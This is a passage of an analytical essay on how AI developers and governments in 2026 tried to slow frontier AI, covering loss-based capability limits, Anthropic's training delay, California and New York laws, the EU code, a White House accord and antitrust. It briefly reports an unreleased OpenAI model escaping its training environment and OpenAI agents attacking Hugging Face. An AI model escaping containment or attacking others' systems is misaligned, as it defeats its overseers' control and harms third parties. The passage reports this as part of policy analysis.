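David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, responded by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government if they believed what they said. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that their statements were a stunt for the elections or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour established companies.

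Daring a company to slow down alone is a good test of its sincerity only if it accepts. Accepting makes its warning more believable, because the company gives up something real. If it refuses, it may be insincere, or it may honestly think that slowing down alone would let someone worse take the lead. Anthropic had published exactly that argument in February.

Karpf (2026) shared Sacks's suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race it wanted to slow, so a slowdown that froze every company's position would benefit it most.

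Olson (2026) argues in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that distrust was the main obstacle to quick action, and that it extended to the people who would check the companies. Anthropic had suggested that METR, which had investigated the OpenAI incident, act as an evaluator. Sceptics complained about METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and those ties might make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. Many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic or accept free use of their models. Nuclear operators solved a similar problem by inspecting one another's plants, but AI companies compete much more directly and would hardly let a rival's engineers watch them train a model.

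Some businesses also had money at stake. Nvidia and Microsoft favour open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. Olson thinks a serious slowdown might lead Washington to restrict them, and that the American companies that use them could then revolt.

Distrust hurts honest companies too. Outsiders can't see whether an executive is sincere, so they treat every proposal as self-interested, and a company gains little credit for a sincere one. Amodei responds by pointing to Anthropic's record and to the pressure that good practices create. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

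This account of how persuasion might work between rivals relies on employees' power to choose where they work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. His more basic objection is that Anthropic encourages rivals to race on capability as well as safety, and that its standard for good safety is still far too low to justify this. Amodei admits that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

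### Limits on how capable a model may be

"Slow down" is a vague norm, so companies can agree with it while disagreeing about what it requires. In late November, OpenAI tried to make it more precise when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

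Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits on how far AI may surpass people could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control,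 and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to work on shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect the measured loss, so a developer could stop at the agreed limit in pretraining and use the computing power it saved to make the model much better at everything else.

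Kaplan's criticism is strong, but it also shows how a dispute over measurement could keep a norm from ever binding anyone, as happened with Do Not Track. Developers could avoid this by using several imperfect measures together, as Pachocki's proposal allows.

The exchange led to one change in conduct. Companies had treated their loss figures as secrets, but Pachocki published OpenAI's, and within two weeks Kaplan had published Anthropic's. Pachocki did so even though competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, as he says in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This is a small example of one developer taking a risk and another following.

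### What the companies actually delayed

The best-documented delays are at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed training environment. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also reported the pause on 18 August. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

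A pause after an accident is fairly weak evidence of a norm. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash may only be repairing a fault, and would lose passengers if it kept flying them. A pause by OpenAI would be stronger evidence if the company stopped because a model had reached an agreed limit, before anything went wrong.

Anthropic's delay comes closer to that. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, the delay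 could use up about half of that lead.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, which the White House has since encouraged across the industry. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents this wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

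Anthropic still developed stronger models that autumn. Kaplan's charts end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the charts, notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from its misuse, but doesn't prevent the company from using it to build the next one. The 14-day wait addresses this, but it is a modest delay if a stronger model appears every month or two.

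Outsiders also can't check what Anthropic would have done otherwise, because only the company knows when it had planned to start training and whether enough chips would have been ready by then. Amodei had political reasons to publicise the delay, since he announced it in an essay that also proposed a federal law, when control of Congress was about to change. The wish to raise money explains the timing less well, because Anthropic had already raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, before the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

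On balance, Anthropic seems to have accepted a real cost, at least for six weeks, nine months after withdrawing its general promise to pause. It did not say that any written rule required the delay. Its conduct in November was therefore stricter than its policy, whereas companies usually promise more than they do. But Anthropic slowed down because its chief executive thought it wise, and it can speed up again if he changes his mind. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

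Musk and Hassabis endorsed pacing but did not announce any delay of their own. Their agreement meets the first test of a norm, which is that people accept it in words, but it is little evidence of a change in conduct.

### The developers who haven't joined

None of the four developers that endorsed pacing in September was Chinese, and Olson thought China unlikely to cooperate with a voluntary slowdown. Amodei accepts that this limits how much American companies can slow down, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow by more than their lead over China.

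If American companies are six months ahead of China's, for example, a six-week delay by all of them uses up about a quarter of their lead. They can use the rest only once, unless the lead grows. Amodei wants to protect the lead by continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development in either country.

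One capable holdout can defeat a norm against building dangerous systems. But if pacing is only meant to gain time for safety research while American companies are ahead, a Chinese developer some months behind isn't yet a critical actor. It becomes one when it catches up, and every month of pacing brings that closer. Followers that learn from the leaders' work may slow down too, so the lead might shrink by less than the delay.

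Meta was not among the four in September, and by October it had a model close to the best. It could take advantage of a slowdown immediately, without having to catch up first.

The number of companies an agreement depends on may also grow. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. That is less than three times what Meta used for its largest Llama model in 2024, so the frontier may need less computing power than many people assumed. This makes an agreement among four companies more fragile, because a fifth or sixth could reach the frontier without enormously more computing power.

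## Do laws strengthen company commitments or replace them?

Anthropic can end its November delay whenever Amodei changes his mind. A law could take that decision away from him and bind his rivals too. On the enforcement view, this legal force makes a company norm real. On the persuasion view, a law is the last stage of a norm's success, when legislators write down what most companies already accept. On the delay view, companies try to block a law, and if they can't, they try to make sure it requires little more than they already do. Safety frameworks are a good test, because publishing one went from a single company's policy to a legal duty in a little over two years.

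### How California made frameworks compulsory

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond what companies were doing. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required annual outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their recommendations centred on transparency.

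The next bill, SB 53, left the content of the frameworks to the companies. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A large developer must now write, publish and follow a framework. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

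Most of the leading American developers already had a framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that it would require what Anthropic and several rivals already did, and that without it companies might disclose less to compete. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta set up a political fund to support Californian candidates who favoured light regulation of AI.

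Before the bill passed, legislators removed a provision that would have required outside audits starting in 2030. The act also doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the first public dispute about compliance began. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with High capability in hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The earlier disputes over late safety reports were also about how a norm applied, but SB 53 lets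 California's attorney general take such a dispute to court. The state does not seem to have fined OpenAI or any other company under the law.

Private plaintiffs may use the act sooner. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on California's computer-crime law and also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by pointing to the agents' autonomy.

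### New York started higher and came down

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it. She signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts.

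New York went further than California in some respects. Its act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state is setting up an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

The industry also spent money on elections. A political fund called Leading the Future, with over $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others, chose the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The industry therefore had no single position on the law, which fits poorly with a simple version of the delay view.

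### Europe's code and Meta's refusal

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Developers that refuse to sign must show this another way, and may have to answer more questions from the European Commission.

The code's chapter on safety applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must give the Commission a safety framework, and a report on each model before they release it in Europe. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. At the time, the companies' own frameworks mostly left outside testing to their discretion.

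| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow the safety rules | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, with revenue above $500 million a year | Largely the same developers | Signatories whose models have systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Give it to the Commission and follow it |
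| Outside testing | Disclose any use of it | Disclose any use of it | Required, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

Developers influenced the code too. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting, but model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, criticised this as privileged access. Every signatory must assess risks from weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The drafters moved large-scale discrimination to a list of risks that companies need only consider.

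OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with the Act, but without the convenience of the code. Customers don't seem to have punished it for refusing. The European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and it doesn't seem to have fined any yet, so it is too early to tell whether refusing was a mistake.

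### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and would gain $100 million by skipping a test its framework requires and launching a model two weeks early. In California it risks a fine of $1 million, so it would still gain $99 million even if it were certain to be caught. The $30 million fine in New York's original act wouldn't have changed the decision either. In Europe the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, so the developer should run the test if it thinks the chance of paying that much is more than one in fifteen.

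This comparison makes the American laws look weaker than they are, because a company can lose more than the fine. An official finding that a developer misled the public would help people who want to sue it, and could frighten business customers. The comparison also makes the European law look stronger than it is, since regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. But the American fines are so small that they can work only if they lead to other losses. On the enforcement view, a company that expects no other losses will treat the fine as a business expense.

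### Trump's "morally binding" accord

The federal government took nearly the opposite approach. On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump and six executives signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

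Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

1. Each company will have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls as well.
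4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them and make sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but they announced no way to enforce any of these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and when a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

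On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 because it calls for outside audits, which California's legislators removed from the bill. But it doesn't call on companies to publish the audit findings or to withhold a model that fails. Responsible Care's outside audits of management practices had no discernible effect.

NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The same was probably true of the White House commitments of 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Amodei had argued two weeks earlier that no company could deal with the danger alone, and the accord does little to address this beyond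 promising meetings.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race could reduce the risks.

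A public promise can sometimes be enforced even if nobody intended it to be, as Nike and Facebook discovered. If a company falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could argue that it had deceived the public. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Trump also said he would appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee the companies, but a committee without legal powers could do little more than criticise them.

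### Did the accord stand in for a federal law?

Congress had two chances to act around the same time. Earlier on the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, so Senator Ted Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill, and it doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

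Cruz was negotiating a different bill with senators from both parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft from these talks would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. But early on 29 September, hours before the executives met Trump for lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. The accord can hardly have caused the stall, unless news that it was coming did.

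The accord was still useful to people who didn't want a law. After the meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation. Duball calls the pact a stopgap. In the pre-emption model, though, voluntary measures prevent a law by persuading its supporters to stop campaigning, and these supporters continued. Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety above their share price. The accord probably served as a temporary substitute for a federal law without being the reason there wasn't one.

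The administration had chosen voluntary arrangements before. Companies could choose whether to take part in the reviews of new models set up by the executive order Trump signed in June 2026. The order gave the government 30 days to review the models, down from 90 in a May draft. A consultant quoted by PPC Land attributes the delay in signing to industry pushback, including from David Sacks. In August, Fortune reported that the White House would not publish the framework for these reviews, and that only participating companies would know the details. A secret framework can't easily become a norm, because outsiders who can't read the rules can't condemn a company for breaking them.

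### Companies that ask for a law

Several developers were publicly asking for regulation by then. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic had already promised to admit such evaluators, and a law would make Meta and SpaceXAI do so too.

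A company can sincerely want a law and still prefer a mild one. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That would be hard to do, because a judge would have to rule on the kind of ambiguous test results that Anthropic itself has struggled with.

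The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. There are decent reasons to want one national rule, since each extra set of state requirements adds work without necessarily adding safety. But a federal law can replace a strict state rule with a looser one. A House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

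OpenAI has a blueprint for a federal law. A review published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint lists its requirements as separate obligations, even though the most important ones depend on earlier steps that it doesn't mention. A law that required audits before anyone had agreed on how to do them would probably produce little more than paperwork.

### A standards body like Wall Street's

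In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test frontier models. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects the brokers and fines those that break the rules. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September.

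FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires nearly every firm that sells shares to the American public to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body without similar legal backing would be more like Responsible Care in its early years, when the worst a member risked was disapproval.

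Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, welcomed outside evaluation but told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to set measurement standards, report failed checks and make companies fix the problems. The proposal was still under discussion in September, and the regular meetings promised in the Joint Commitment fall far short of a regulator.

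### The Paris Call on AI

An international version, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, was weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

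OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already accepted stricter versions of both promises when they signed the European code. The Call might have mattered more if it had brought in companies or governments outside the code, but Meta didn't sign it, and neither did Google, the United States or China. It resembles the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity, which also attracted many supporters but lacked the governments whose conduct mattered most.

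### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law limits what companies can promise one another. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three oil companies agreed to pump less, their customers would pay higher prices. An agreement between AI developers to train their next models more slowly looks similar to a customer, whatever its purpose.

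An agreement between competitors can break competition law even if its purpose is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a profession couldn't exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

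Antitrust law can protect safety too. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back equipment that reduced smog. The carmakers settled without admitting it. Companies that are free to agree on how fast to improve their products may agree to improve them too slowly, and outsiders can't easily tell whether such an agreement is meant to improve safety or to limit competition.

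On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

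The subscribers' case looks difficult if it rests only on public statements, because courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and "Dario is right" is weak evidence of one. Companies may legally copy one another as long as each decides for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their loss figures one after the other, and each could slow down in the hope that the other would follow. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. The riskiest option is a deal in which each company slows down because the others have promised to, which is what Amodei's plan most needed.

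Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That position seems sensible for shared testing methods and warnings about incidents, which courts usually judge by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Guidance would help less with a limit on the pace of training, because even if regulators promise not to sue, customers still can. Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment doesn't protect the companies' meetings from such lawsuits either.

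Antitrust law therefore strengthens the case for legislation, because Congress could legally set a speed limit that the companies might not be allowed to agree on among themselves.

### Does a law freeze a norm at the level companies chose?

In the United States, laws have mostly followed what the largest AI companies already do. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which the largest had already done, and lets them decide what the frameworks contain. Proposals that asked for more than current practice, such as compulsory audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, all failed or were removed before the bills became law. The delay view predicts this outcome when companies can't block a law. The outcome also fits the persuasion view, since legislators may find it easier to agree on what respectable companies already do.

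California's SB 53 lets a company lower its own safety standard as long as it publishes the new one. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the act and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, with the act in force, it withdrew its general promise to pause, which SB 53 did not require. The act does make a company explain changes to its compliance framework, which should make silent revisions rarer.

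The act may also discourage precise promises. A developer that writes "we will test every three months" can now be fined for testing three days late, while one that writes "we will test regularly" probably can't. Anthropic's admission of a three-day delay in 2024 would be riskier today. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project shows how useful vague wording can be to a developer.

Still, under the act a company can no longer stop publishing a framework because it has lost interest, and it breaks the law if it ignores the one it publishes. These duties should matter most when competition gets worse. There is also little sign so far that they have replaced voluntary effort. Anthropic, for example, delayed training in November although no law required it to.

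Europe is the main exception. Its code requires more outside evaluation than most companies had promised. They signed anyway, because the AI Act already applied to them whether or not they signed, and few wanted to leave such a large market. This allowed the drafters to ask for more, and it shows that a law can require more than companies have already promised.

A law can also become outdated. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When legislators chose that figure, future frontier models seemed very likely to exceed it. If Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, as Sam McCandlish disclosed in December, some of the most capable models in the world may not count as frontier models in California. That depends on which stages of training his figure includes. The European threshold is ten times lower and would still cover most of them. California's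 Department of Technology has to review the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change it.
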